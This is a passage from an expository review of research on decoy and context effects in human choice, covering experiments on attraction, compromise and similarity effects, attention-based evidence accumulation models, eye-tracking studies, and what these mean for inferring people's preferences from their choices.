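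To show that the explanation could work, the researchers simulated choices with an evidence accumulation model, in which support for each option builds up over time until one reaches a threshold. In this model, how fast support builds depends on how an option compares with each of its rivals. When both attributes had equal weight, the simulated choosers split evenly between X and Y in pairs, and the context effects were about equally large for both jobs. When length had more weight, the choosers favoured Y in pairs, but the context effects remained and became larger for Y than for X. (Getting the effects to run backwards for both jobs took a further assumption, about how people weigh advantages against disadvantages.)

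If experience only settles the weights, experienced people's answers reflect stable weights that are worth measuring, but the menu still affects those answers, so an analyst has to allow for it. If experience also stopped people from judging each option against the others on the menu, the analyst could ignore the menu.

The simulations can't show which of these is true of people. Liu and Trueblood offer them as an illustration and say that other explanations probably exist. A much simpler explanation may account for a good deal of the data.

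### Did anyone change their mind about X and Y?

The compromise figures above compare one three-job menu with another. Liu and Trueblood don't compare either menu with the plain pair, but the averages in their charts allow that comparison, and the result suggests a different interpretation from theirs. These are the shares for the group that chose first in Experiment 1. The remaining choices went to the decoy.

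| Jobs on offer | X, choosing only | Y, choosing only | X, doing the jobs | Y, doing the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 51% | 49% | 34% | 66% |
| X, Y and the longer, easier job | 21% | 41% | 16% | 56% |
| X, Y and the shorter, harder job | 47% | 23% | 32% | 21% |

Neither X nor Y is ever chosen more often when the extra job is added, so these results don't violate regularity. The extra job mostly takes choices from the job most like it. The longer, easier job takes 30 points from X and only 8 from Y, while the shorter, harder one takes 26 points from Y and only 4 from X.

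Suppose each worker had a fixed ranking of the jobs within each block. When the longer, easier job is added, the workers who rank it first switch to it, and everyone else keeps their choice of X or Y. If X loses 30 points to the new job and Y loses 8, the averages match those in the experiment. The same explanation works whenever one option is added to a fixed pair and neither of the original two gains, since it only requires choosing which people rank the added option first.

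Most of these rankings are natural. A worker who prefers 12 shapes to 16 because small counts are easy may well prefer even fewer. The only strange rankings are those of the few workers who prefer the longest job, then Y, then X, and careless clicks could explain some of these.

Fixed rankings would also explain why the reversed effect grew for Y and shrank for X. Workers who hate long jobs choose Y from the pair, but choose the two-screen job when it is offered. More workers felt this way after doing the jobs, so more could switch from Y to the two-screen job and fewer could switch from X to the longest one.

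Workers seem to have differed widely in their tastes. Liu and Trueblood's model of the choices between X and Y included a personal baseline for each worker, and it accounted for about three quarters of the variation in both experiments. The average shifts between blocks were modest, so the baselines probably explained most of this share.

The weak reversed attraction effect may have a similar cause. Y and its decoy have the same number of screens, so a worker who looks only at that number can't tell them apart and will sometimes pick the decoy. Nearly everyone who picks the decoy would otherwise have picked Y. In the group that did the jobs first in Experiment 1, for instance, Y's share was 7 points lower when its own decoy was offered than when X's was, and 9% of choices went to Y's decoy.

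The attraction menus don't show a clear breach of regularity either. In some blocks of Experiment 2, X gained two or three points over the plain pair when Y's attraction decoy was on offer, but that gain could easily be noise. One block of Experiment 1 can't be checked because its chart appears to repeat the numbers from Experiment 2.

Averages can't show which interpretation is right, but each worker saw each menu six times per block, and Liu and Trueblood have published their data. A better test would check whether any workers who reliably choose Y over X start choosing X when the two-screen job appears. The menu has changed their preference between X and Y if they do, but not if they only switch from Y to the two-screen job.

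So the study's evidence that context effects persist once a preference is settled is weaker than it first appears. Liu and Trueblood also never found a standard attraction or compromise effect, so they couldn't test whether experience removes one. Their simulations suggest that standard effects would persist too, but they say an experiment is needed to test this.

The experience was also brief, and people learn less from one online session of counting shapes than from years of flying or cooking. Workers also chose most of their jobs themselves, and a worker who avoids long jobs from the start learns little about how bad they are. Everyone did each job once in the counting-only block, but half of the workers did that block after making all their choices.

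### Practice can make people consistent without making them immune

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) examined more closely which kinds of practice help in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They played unpleasant noises to 84 students. The noises varied in loudness, length and how many points the student earned for listening, and points were worth money. Some students began with hard choices, in which a louder noise might pay more. Others began with easy choices, in which the two noises differed only in how much they paid. Two other groups made no choices at this stage and only read about the noises or listened to them.

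All the students then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, listened to the ones they chose, and finally rated all ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. Contradictions became significantly less common over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. The researchers suggest that this group had already worked out its preferences during the warm-up. The evidence for that is modest, because the total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly between the groups they had planned to compare.

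Confidence showed the opposite pattern. Students who had practised on easy choices expressed the strongest preferences afterwards, and those who had practised on hard ones expressed the weakest. Asking people how sure they are may therefore be a poor way to find out whose preferences are settled.

In another of their studies, 39 students each chose a microwave oven from 12 sets of three and then rated all the ovens. The students got faster and said they were surer of how much each attribute mattered to them. They picked an oven they later rated below another in the same set in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six.

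That is an improvement, but random choices would score about 67%, so even the later choices agreed poorly with the ratings. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' tastes had simply drifted over the session.

Hoeffler and Ariely didn't test whether practice protects people from context effects. Liu and Trueblood's account predicts that someone can be quite sure how much they care about price and power and still find an oven more appealing next to a worse version of it.

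What people learn from practice may also depend on which options they choose between. Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, argued that preferences learned in context are unstable. If a decoy is present while people practise, they can use it to settle the choice without working out how they would trade one attribute against another. When the decoy is removed, they are still unsure how much weight to give each attribute. Hoeffler and Ariely's easy choices fit this idea, since people could also settle those by spotting the worse option.

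Shen and Liu (2016) found nearly the opposite. Students first chose products in six categories, either from pairs or from pairs with an attraction decoy added. After a five-minute distraction, they chose from menus with a new middle option. Those who had practised on pairs chose the middle option 47% of the time, about the same as students with no practice (49%). Those who had practised with decoys chose it only 31% of the time. A second experiment gave a similar result using six rounds of laptop choices, which were meant to make remembering one favourite product less helpful.

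The researchers conclude that the decoy helped students learn attribute weights. They may be right, but the experimenters had chosen which product the decoy would favour. If it pushed a student towards fast processors and the student kept wanting them, the later choice was stable because of the earlier context. A preference that holds when the options change may still have been formed by an earlier set of options, and whether it counts as the person's true preference is a separate question. Five minutes is also a short time over which to test whether a preference lasts.

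### Thinking longer about the same choice

People can also change their answers without new experience, just by taking more time. To observe this, Gaudeul and Crosetto asked people in Grenoble to buy a fixed amount of petrol as cheaply as possible. Each offer showed a quantity and a price but not the price per litre, so people had to estimate which was the best value. The decoy had the same quantity as the target but a higher price.

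People had 20 seconds per screen and could change their selection as often as they liked. Afterwards, the computer drew one of those seconds at random and paid according to the offer selected at that moment. If the person hadn't clicked by then, it picked an offer at random. This gave people a reason to select a decent offer early and then look for a better one.

In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over the competitor rose to about 25 percentage points within the first few seconds and then fell almost to zero. Most of the fall came from people revising their choices, and the rest came from slower people, who were less drawn to the target in the first place. In the second experiment, with 198 people and hardly any students, the lead fell to about a third of its peak. The compromise effect was reversed, as in Liu and Trueblood's experiments. It also rose and then fell,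 but it did not disappear.

Repetition made no visible difference. The rise and fall appeared on the first screens, and people showed no sign of learning to ignore the decoy over the next 40 or so. John Hey's gamblers were still contradicting themselves in their fifth session, which also suggests that repeating a choice does little by itself.

Gaudeul and Crosetto explain the revisions by supposing that people narrow the menu as they go. After a first choice, they compare it only with the runner-up. By then they have usually ruled out the decoy, so it no longer influences them. The payment scheme may also have inflated the early peak. When any quick choice is better than leaving the outcome to chance, it makes sense to start with the target, because it is clearly better than the decoy.

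The effect declined except when the target and the competitor cost the same per litre. In that case people kept favouring the target to the end, which makes sense because more arithmetic gave them no reason to switch. But this limits what the experiment can show about tastes. In the other cases, thinking longer helped people because one offer was the cheapest. Reflection may similarly lead someone back to a flight they firmly prefer, but a person with no firm preference may keep choosing whichever flight the decoy favours.

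Liu and Trueblood sorted their workers' choices by speed into five groups. The attraction effect was reversed among the fastest choices and took its standard form among slower ones. This need not conflict with the results above, because the timescales differ. Their workers took four or five seconds on average, which is about when Gaudeul and Crosetto's participants made their first click. Experiments with deadlines also tend to find that the attraction effect grows over the first few seconds. An effect that takes a few seconds to build up and longer to wear off would fit all of these findings, but nobody has yet tracked it through both stages with choices that depend on taste.

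Another problem with sorting choices by speed is that some people are faster than others. A worker who always wants the fewest screens can answer quickly and will never pick the middle job, so the fast choices will show a reversed compromise effect even if nobody's preference changes as they think. In Experiment 1, the target did better among slower choices on the compromise menus, but this trend disappeared once Liu and Trueblood allowed for differences between workers. The compromise trend remained in Experiment 2, and the trend for the attraction effect remained in both experiments.

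Rath and colleagues found an attraction effect even when people had unlimited time and had to compare the products in pairs, which suggests that haste isn't the only cause. Participants saw three blurred products and could unblur any two at a time, as often as they liked. Each time, they had to click on the better of the two before moving on. Across 40 people, the target got 54.6% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, where 50% would mean no effect. The study didn't run the same choices at normal speed, so the effect may have been weaker than usual.

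Their second experiment suggests that the comparisons people make matter more than the time they have. Twenty participants had to pick the figure with the greatest total bar length. On each trial, the researchers blocked one of the three possible comparisons and evened out how long each figure was visible before the final choice. When participants couldn't compare the competitor with the decoy, the target got 57% of the choices between target and competitor. When they couldn't compare the target with the decoy, the target got 42%, reversing the attraction effect. The figures were of the same kind in both cases, and only the available comparisons differed.

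## How attention can produce and reverse context effects

When Rath and colleagues stopped people from comparing the target with the decoy, the attraction effect reversed. In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues propose a model of choice that allows for such reversals. In the model, people compare two options at a time on a single attribute, and the time they spend on each comparison determines which option benefits from the decoy. Someone whose opinion of each flight's price and speed never changes can therefore show a standard context effect, a reversed one or none.

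### One comparison at a time

Take flights A and B again, and score each from 0 to 1 on cheapness and speed, with higher scores better. Flight A gets 0.6 for cheapness and 0.4 for speed, while flight B gets 0.4 and 0.6. The decoy gets 0.38 and 0.58, so it is slightly dearer and slightly slower than B. That makes B the target and A the competitor. With three flights and two attributes, there are six possible comparisons, and the model has four rules:

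1. While the traveller compares two flights on an attribute, the better one gains support at a rate equal to the difference between their scores. The worse one loses support at the same rate, and the third flight's support doesn't change.
2. Each comparison lasts for a random length of time, and the average length can depend on how similar the two scores are.
3. When a comparison ends, the traveller moves to one of the other five at random, regardless of any earlier comparisons.
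4. The traveller chooses the first flight whose support reaches a threshold.

Trueblood and colleagues tried three versions of the timing rule. In the first, the traveller spends longer comparing similar scores, perhaps because they are harder to tell apart. The average time is exp(−λd), where d is the difference between the scores and λ controls how quickly the time falls as d grows. In the second, the traveller spends longer comparing dissimilar scores, with an average time of log(1 + λd). In the third, every comparison takes equally long on average.

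The scores add up to 1.00 for both A and B and to 0.96 for the decoy, but the traveller in the model never adds them up. Support builds only through comparisons, so it depends on which comparisons the traveller makes and for how long.

### Which flight profits from the decoy

Suppose the traveller spends longer on similar scores and λ is 5. One pass through all six comparisons then has these average results:

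| Comparison | Difference | Average time | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and decoy, cheapness | 0.02 | 0.90 | B gains 0.018 |
| B and decoy, speed | 0.02 | 0.90 | B gains 0.018 |
| A and decoy, cheapness | 0.22 | 0.33 | A gains 0.073 |
| A and decoy, speed | 0.18 | 0.41 | Decoy gains 0.073 |
| A and B, cheapness | 0.20 | 0.37 | A gains 0.074 |
| A and B, speed | 0.20 | 0.37 | B gains 0.074 |

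The other flight in each comparison loses the same amount. B therefore ends the pass at +0.036, A at 0 and the decoy at −0.036. B beats the decoy only slightly, but it does so on both attributes, and the traveller dwells on both advantages. A beats the decoy easily on cheapness but loses that gain on speed. A's score is exactly 0 because λ is 5, but in this example B finishes ahead of A for any positive λ.

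The other timing rules give different totals:

| Timing rule | B (target) | A (competitor) | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores take longer | +0.036 | 0.000 | −0.036 |
| All comparisons take equally long | +0.040 | +0.040 | −0.080 |
| Dissimilar scores take longer | +0.004 | +0.048 | −0.052 |

If every comparison takes one unit of time, A and B tie because each is better than the decoy by a total of 0.04. If dissimilar scores take longer to compare, the traveller spends less time on B's narrow advantages and more on A's large advantage in cheapness. The traveller then favours A, which is a reversed attraction effect.

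These are averages, and chance has a large influence on any single choice. The simulations behind the main results used a threshold of 0.2, so B, gaining an average of 0.036 per pass, would need five or six passes to reach it. A single comparison between A and B typically moves each of them by twice B's average gain per pass. The model therefore predicts that people choose B more often than A, but far from always.

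The table also helps interpret the experiment by Rath and colleagues. Besides the two conditions already described, they had a third in which people couldn't compare the target with the competitor, and the target's share was 50%. All three results fit the equal-times rule. If only one of the two main options can be compared with the decoy, only that option gains from beating it, and if both can, they gain equally. If λ were 5 and people spent more time comparing similar scores, blocking the target–competitor comparison should have left the target ahead, and blocking the target–decoy comparison should have produced roughly a tie. But the study analysed only 18 people, who were judging bar lengths, and the researchers had not predicted the full reversal.

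### Effects that come from variance

The compromise and similarity effects need a different explanation, because no option gains support on average. In the simulated compromise menu, the decoy scores 0.05 for cheapness and 0.95 for speed, so each of the three flights now has two scores that add up to 1. If one flight beats another on speed, it loses by the same amount on cheapness. Because the differences are equal, the two comparisons take equally long, and support for all three flights stays flat when averaged over many simulated choices.

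In any one choice, however, the comparisons come in a random order and last for random times, so each flight's support fluctuates. The first flight to reach the threshold wins, so the flight whose support varies most has the best chance. Its support is also more likely to fall a long way, but the model has no lower threshold at which a flight drops out.

A comparison typically moves support by the difference between the two flights multiplied by the average time the traveller spends comparing them. With λ at 5, this movement is 0.074 for B and A, 0.061 for B and the decoy, and only 0.035 for A and the decoy, which are so different that the traveller spends very little time comparing them. The variance of a flight's support is proportional to the sum of the squared movements from its comparisons. B is in both of the comparisons with larger movements, so its variance is 37% higher than A's.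 B, the middle option, therefore wins more often.

The similarity effect works the same way. The decoy in this simulation is very close to A, with scores of 0.59 and 0.41, so B is the target again. Comparing B with either A or the decoy produces large movements, while comparing A with the decoy produces almost none. B's variance is about twice A's.

If the traveller spends longer on dissimilar scores, the compromise effect reverses. The comparison between A and the extreme decoy produces the largest movements, and A's variance is nearly four times B's. The similarity effect remains because A and its near-twin still differ too little to move each other.

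By the same calculation, equal times reverse the compromise effect. B's variance exceeds A's only if λ is above about 2.3, so people have to favour similar pairs quite strongly. Trueblood and colleagues drew λ from 0 to 5 when simulating their attraction and similarity experiments, but needed values from 5 to 10 to get a compromise effect. The model can produce all three effects with one mechanism and a single value of λ, but the compromise effect is the most sensitive to that value.

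### Directing attention to similar or dissimilar pairs

Trueblood and colleagues then tried to control the timing rule in people. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which of three businesses to invest in, based on ratings out of 100 from two financial advisors. Before each choice, half of the participants had to find the two businesses that the first advisor had rated most similarly, and then do the same for the second advisor. The other half had to find the two rated most differently. Everyone got feedback, and the ratings of the correct pair stayed in colour while they chose.

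Separate experiments tested each context effect, with 99 people for attraction, 120 for similarity and 99 for compromise. The paper's abstract gives the total as 317, one fewer than these numbers add up to. A later version of *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* raised the total to 887 without changing the main conclusions. The figures below come from the earlier, smaller experiments. As before, each is the target's share of the choices between it and the competitor, with 95% intervals in brackets.

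| Effect | Found similar pairs | Found dissimilar pairs | Prediction for dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 55% (50–61) | 47% (42–51) | Reversed |
| Similarity | 53% (48–57) | 54% (50–59) | Standard |
| Compromise | 62% (55–68) | 56% (50–62) | Reversed |

The attraction results support the model best. The two groups differed by almost nine points in the predicted direction, and their intervals barely overlap. The evidence for a reversal is weak, though, because the interval for the dissimilar group includes 50%. The compromise effect didn't reverse. It was somewhat smaller in the dissimilar group, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The model predicted no reversal of the similarity effect, and none appeared.

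Trueblood and colleagues give several possible reasons for the mismatch. After finding the most dissimilar pair, people could still compare any businesses they liked, so the task may have influenced their attention only weakly. The position of the businesses on the screen also seems to have mattered. In the compromise experiment, the dissimilar group chose the target 65% of the time when it was in the middle row, with the two extreme options above and below it, and 51% to 53% of the time when it was in the top or bottom row. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and even the lower figures show no effect rather than a reversed one.

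Colour is another possible explanation for the attraction results, though the similarity experiment suggests it is not enough on its own. People may tend to choose whatever stands out on the screen. In the attraction menus, the similar group always saw the target and decoy in colour and never the competitor, while the dissimilar group saw both of the competitor's ratings in colour but only one of the target's. In the similarity experiment, the dissimilar group saw both of the target's ratings in colour and neither of the competitor's, and the similar group saw the opposite. If colour were enough, the target should have done much better in the dissimilar group, but the difference was only about one point.

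### Comparing one attribute with another

Every participant looked for either similar or dissimilar pairs before choosing, so it is hard to tell which group's behaviour changed. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) provide a rough baseline in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*. They extended the same model to include comparisons between one option's score on one attribute and another option's score on a different attribute. Such comparisons are hard when processor speed is given in gigahertz and memory size in gigabytes, but easy when both are rated out of 10.

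In one simulation, the decoy helps either the target or the competitor, depending on whether people compare scores within or across attributes. The target laptop scores 0.3 for its processor and 0.7 for its memory, the competitor scores 0.7 and 0.3, and the decoy scores 0.2 and 0.6. When similar scores get more time and λ is 5, comparing the laptops once within each attribute gives the target +0.121 and the competitor −0.026. Comparing them once across attributes swaps these values, because the competitor's 0.7 for its processor is slightly higher than the decoy's 0.6 for memory, and this close comparison gets more time. If people make both kinds of comparison equally often, the decoy helps neither laptop.

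Hayes and colleagues tested this with 954 people. When the attributes had different units, the target's share was 68% on attraction menus and 65% on compromise menus. When expert reviewers rated both attributes out of 10, the shares were 53% and 48%. When the ratings came from two reviewers who had each judged the whole product, they were 48% and 49%. In a second experiment, the researchers found that the common scale caused the drop, not the use of ratings itself. Ratings from two reviewers who used different scales still produced an attraction effect of 61%, which disappeared when the scores were converted to percentages.

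The attention model predicted these results, but Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler explanation is possible. Two ratings on the same scale are easy to add. Someone who adds them gives each product a single total, and a decoy doesn't change the totals of the other two products.

Two reviewers who share a rating scale are much like two financial advisors who share one, but the two studies used different products and layouts, so comparing them is only suggestive. If the attraction and compromise figures are about 48% and 49% when people get no instructions, then finding similar pairs created both effects. Finding dissimilar pairs left the attraction figure about the same and raised the compromise figure, contrary to the model's prediction. Perhaps both tasks also made people look at one advisor's ratings at a time, which discouraged them from adding or comparing ratings across advisors.

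### Position on the screen

The rule for which comparison comes next can also depend on the layout, since people may find it easier to compare neighbours. Trueblood and colleagues looked for this in an earlier experiment in which 75 students picked the largest of three rectangles in a row. These are the target's shares in each left-to-right order, where T is the target, C the competitor and D the decoy:

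| Order | Attraction | Similarity | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| D T C | 63% | 64% | 59% |
| C T D | 56% | 60% | 57% |
| T D C | 59% | 60% | 56% |
| C D T | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| T C D | 42% | 52% | 47% |
| D C T | 37% | 47% | 41% |

The same kinds of rectangle produced results ranging from a clear attraction effect to a clear reversal. An experimenter who averaged over the six orders would report a share of about 51% and might conclude that the decoy had hardly any influence.

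Trueblood and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people compare neighbouring options more often. Their simulation made these comparisons about 2.5 times as likely as comparisons between the two end options. With the values they used for the attraction menu, putting the target in the middle makes its average gain about six times the competitor's. Putting the competitor in the middle makes the gains almost equal, and the competitor's support also varies more. English speakers read from left to right, which might explain why the target did better on the left than on the right when the decoy was in the middle.

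A cruder explanation, that people favour the middle rectangle and after that the left one, regardless of the decoy, fits the attraction column nearly as well. With the decoy on the left, the target got 63% when it was in the middle and 37% when the competitor was, which averages to 50%. With the decoy on the right, the average is 49%. A modest effect remains only with the decoy in the middle, where the average is 54%. The compromise column is similar, with averages of 50% to 52%. The similarity effect is more robust, with an average of 56% or 57% for every position of the decoy.

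A preference for the middle could come from attention, so the two explanations are compatible. Trueblood and colleagues also fitted four versions of their model to each student's choices and response times. The best version included both the extra time for similar pairs and the influence of position. Versions with only one of these wrongly predicted that the competitor would beat the target overall.

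Attempts to find general rules about layout have had mixed results. According to the review by Spektor and colleagues, a table with one option per row produces standard attraction and compromise effects but a reversed similarity effect. With one option per column, the similarity effect is standard, the compromise effect reverses and the attraction effect nearly disappears. Yet Hayes and colleagues found standard attraction and compromise effects when they showed laptops in columns. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found that the strength of the effect depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics, but not on whether information was grouped by option or by attribute. The American Marketing Association's *Horizontal Product Displays Make the "Decoy Effect" More Powerful*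 describes eleven studies in which the attraction effect was stronger when products were side by side than when they were stacked.

Spektor and colleagues also describe rectangle experiments in which the attraction effect reversed when the rectangles formed a triangle instead of a row. A preference for comparing neighbours can't explain this by itself. In a triangle, no rectangle is in the middle and every pair is adjacent, so the target should have kept its advantage if people still spent longer comparing similar pairs.

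### What attention does in two older models

Most models of context effects include some form of attention, as *Theories of Context Effects in Multialternative, Multiattribute Choice* points out, but they use it in different ways. In multialternative decision field theory, attention switches at random between attributes. While attention is on price, the model compares each flight's price with the average price of the others and adds the result to that flight's support, while earlier support decays.

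These jumps alone produce the similarity effect, because similar flights rise and fall together and take choices from each other. The attraction and compromise effects also need lateral inhibition, in which options suppress each other more strongly the closer they are. A decoy that is clearly worse than the target ends up with negative support, and inhibition from a negative value raises the nearby target's support. On a compromise menu, the middle option inhibits both extremes strongly, while the extremes barely inhibit each other. This makes support for the two extremes rise and fall together, so they take choices from each other.

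This account of the compromise effect makes an odd prediction, discussed in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice* (Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, 2014). If someone picks one extreme and then learns that it is sold out, they should tend to switch to the opposite extreme, because support for it was also high at the time. Marius Usher and co-workers tested this and found that people more often switched to the middle option. Defenders of the theory replied that people who choose an extreme are probably paying more attention to one attribute. Someone who cares mostly about price would move from the cheapest flight to the next cheapest.

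Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote's own model, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, also compares options in pairs, but attention doesn't move during a choice. Each comparison has a fixed weight, given by the same formula as the time for similar scores, exp(−λd). The model adds up an option's weighted advantages and disadvantages, and the total sets the constant rate at which support for that option grows. Starting points and rates vary randomly from one choice to the next.

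In its simplest form, this model gives the same result for the attraction menu as before. With λ at 5, B's rate is 0.036 above the baseline, A's is at the baseline and the decoy's is 0.036 below it. On the compromise and similarity menus, all three rates are equal. Attention doesn't fluctuate during a choice in this model, so variance can't break the tie. The model instead has to assume that people weigh disadvantages differently from advantages. It also has a setting that makes balanced options more or less attractive than lopsided ones.

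The older model is easier to fit to data but has trouble explaining reversals. Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) found that it couldn't account for choices and response times together, and that it did worst on reversed attraction effects. Nobody has shown that the newer model does better in a direct comparison. Trueblood and colleagues say they didn't set out to make that comparison, and describe their work as a framework for testing different ideas about attention. If researchers can choose the timing rule after seeing the data, the framework can fit a standard, missing or reversed effect, so a good fit is weak evidence about what people did. Independent measures of attention, such as eye movements, can limit that choice.

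### Reversals from a blurred view of the options

Spektor and colleagues suggest that reversals may instead occur because people don't see the options clearly enough. Suppose the traveller has only a vague idea of each flight's price and speed, and can tell that B and the decoy are alike but not that B is better. The decoy then takes choices from B, as in the similarity effect, so A becomes more popular relative to B. This uncertainty also weakens the compromise effect, because the traveller can't be sure that B lies between the other two flights. The similarity effect remains, since it requires only a rough sense of which flights are alike.

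Spektor and colleagues illustrated this by sampling one blurred impression of each option and checking how the three options appeared arranged. The decoy usually looked worse than the target, correctly, when the impressions were precise, but often looked only similar to it when they were vague. This illustration isn't a full model of choice, because it doesn't specify how people decide after forming an impression.

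This account explains many results. One experiment removed the attraction effect by replacing numerical ratings of a television's picture quality with pictures of varying haziness. The compromise effect reversed when people had to learn what gambles were worth by sampling them. The attraction effect also disappeared when people had 1.5 seconds to choose among options that were hard to read, whereas the similarity effect has appeared when people had only a quarter of a second. When people choose a decoy that is slightly worse than the target, those choices reduce the target's share, not the competitor's.

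Attention can also explain a reversed similarity effect. A similarity decoy usually lies just beyond its neighbour, towards the edge of the menu. Someone who looks closely enough to tell the two apart may notice that the neighbour is now the middle option and start to favour it. Across eight experiments with no time limit, the quickest choices showed the standard similarity effect and the slowest showed the reverse.

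If blurring fully explains a reversed attraction effect, the reversal is compatible with a stable preference. The traveller may always prefer B to the decoy but sometimes confuse the two. Clearer information should then restore the standard effect. The attention model does not predict this, because it assumes the traveller knows the scores and produces the reversal through the comparisons alone.

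The experiment by Rath and colleagues favours the attention model on this point, because blocking comparisons reversed the effect even though people saw every figure for equally long. But blocking the comparison between the target and the decoy also makes it harder to notice which is better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a blurred view of how the two are related. The results of Hayes and colleagues are harder to explain by blurring. Ratings of 65% for a laptop's processor and 41% for its memory are at least as easy to read as 4.0 gigahertz and 16 gigabytes, yet the context effects appeared with the physical units and vanished with the percentages.

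## What hidden attention does to preference inference

Suppose two travellers both pick the cheaper of two flights. The first is short of money and so looks mainly at the prices. The second would pay more to get home sooner, but also looks mainly at the prices because the booking site prints them in large red type and the flight times in small grey type. They make the same choice, but the first traveller attends to price because of what they value, while the second is led by the layout to a choice that misrepresents what they value.

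In the attention model from the previous section, support builds up while a person compares two options. If we add a term for how much the person cares about each attribute, the average support for one flight over another is

w₁t₁d₁ + w₂t₂d₂

For each attribute, d is the difference between the flights, w is how much the person cares about each unit of difference, and t is the time spent comparing. The attribute weight that a researcher fits to choices is the product of w and t. Someone who cares twice as much about price as another person but looks at it for half as long would have the same weight and make the same choices. So choices alone don't identify w, however many the researcher collects. To identify w, researchers also have to measure attention or make assumptions about it.

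### Where people look

Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they chose between three gambles. They had first adjusted the prizes for each person until the main options were about equally attractive. On attraction menus, the target got 56% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor (95% interval 51% to 60%). On compromise menus it got 53%, but the interval of 49% to 57% includes 50%, which would mean no effect.

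People also spent more of their looking time on the target than on the competitor, by 1.4 percentage points on attraction menus and 2.2 points on compromise menus. The differences were small but fairly consistent across people (0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations).

Molter and colleagues then fitted a model in which a gamble's value doesn't depend on the other options. Support for a gamble builds in proportion to its value, but at only about 69% of the full rate while the person is looking elsewhere. The model has no rule for comparing options, so any context effect it predicts must come from the recorded eye movements. It described 36 of the 40 people better than any of four rival models, including multialternative decision field theory. Across people, the predicted and observed strengths of the two effects correlated at 0.76 for attraction and 0.82 for compromise.

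If this model were right, an analyst with a gaze recording could recover values that hold across menus, but there are reasons to doubt that gaze explains everything. Explaining the choices of most people with very strong attraction effects required an extra rule, in which similar options suppress each other. When people looked longer at an attraction decoy, they chose the target more often, whereas the model predicts that they would choose the decoy more often. The compromise menus also had the larger shift in gaze but the smaller shift in choices. Molter and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes eye movements as given and doesn't explain why people look at targets more.

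*Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) found that a preference already forming can't fully explain why people look longer at an option. In four experiments, 147 people picked the better of two gambles, shown as rectangles whose colour and angle stood for the prize and the chance of winning it. On many trials a third rectangle also appeared, and after a tenth of a second a signal marked it as unavailable. Most participants then had 1.5 seconds to answer.

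The researchers tracked the eyes of 23 of these people. People looked longer at the unavailable gamble when it was more valuable (an effect of 1.30 standard deviations), and the longer they looked at it, the less often they picked the best gamble. Their first glance was also more likely to land on a valuable option, even after the researchers controlled for each person's eventual choice.

This distraction did little harm to preference inference. People more often picked the unavailable gamble or ran out of time, but how they divided their other choices between the two available gambles did not reliably change. A researcher who discarded the failed trials could still have estimated the score gap between those two. When Gluth and colleagues gave 24 people six seconds instead, the unavailable gamble no longer reduced accuracy, but a context effect appeared, in which the split between the available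 gambles depended on which of them the unavailable one resembled.

People don't always look longer at the option they value more. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, asked 31 hungry people how much they would pay for various snacks, then showed them the snacks in pairs. People looked longer at the snack they valued more when choosing which to eat, and at the one they valued less when choosing which to avoid. (The reported tests imply effects of about 1.4 and 0.9 standard deviations, respectively.) Another 32 people did a similar task with circles of dots, and looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked which had more and at the one with fewer when asked which had fewer. Leaving out the last two looks of each trial didn't change the result, so people weren't just glancing at the item they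 were about to select.

A long look therefore suggests that an option is relevant to the question. The same eye movements could mean liking under one instruction and disliking under another. For example, an annotator asked which of two responses is more harmful will presumably look longer at the more harmful one.

Where people look when they choose also can't explain the effects of a context they met earlier. In a 2025 eye-tracking experiment, people learned the payoffs of options shown in fixed groups, then chose between new combinations. They tended to prefer options that had done well within their original group, even when the alternative paid more on average. The best-fitting models combined an option's actual payoff with its standing in the group. Models in which learning depended on where people looked did poorly. If people store values that already depend on context, correcting for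 gaze when they choose won't remove that dependence.

### A cycle without a third option

The attention model can also produce inconsistent choices when people see only two options at a time. The following example is calculated from the model, not based on data from people.

Take three new flights, scored on cheapness and speed. Flight A scores 0.6 and 0.3, flight B scores 0.4 and 0.4, and flight C scores 0.2 and 0.5. The traveller spends longer comparing similar scores, with an average time of exp(−5d) for a difference of d. If the traveller compares each pair once on each attribute, the average results are as follows (rounded):

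| Pair | Cheapness | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A gains 0.074 | B gains 0.061 | A ahead by 0.013 |
| B and C | B gains 0.074 | C gains 0.061 | B ahead by 0.013 |
| A and C | A gains 0.054 | C gains 0.074 | C ahead by 0.019 |

Flight A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, although the flights' scores don't change. A is 0.2 cheaper than B and 0.4 cheaper than C, but the traveller spends so little time on the 0.4 difference that it adds less support for A than the 0.2 difference does.

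Suppose that comparison times follow an exponential distribution and that the threshold is 0.2, as in the earlier simulations. With these leads, the model chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and C over A 75%. These figures badly violate the product rule and narrowly violate the triangle inequality, because 66% for A over B is more than the sum of 25% for A over C and 34% for C over B. So they couldn't come from a traveller who draws a complete ranking at random each time, either.

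A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison would rank C first, B second and A third. If the traveller cares equally about cheapness and speed, adding up the scores gives 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, which is the reverse order. With equal comparison times, the model would favour A over B, B over C and A over C.

### When comparing attributes gives a consistent ranking

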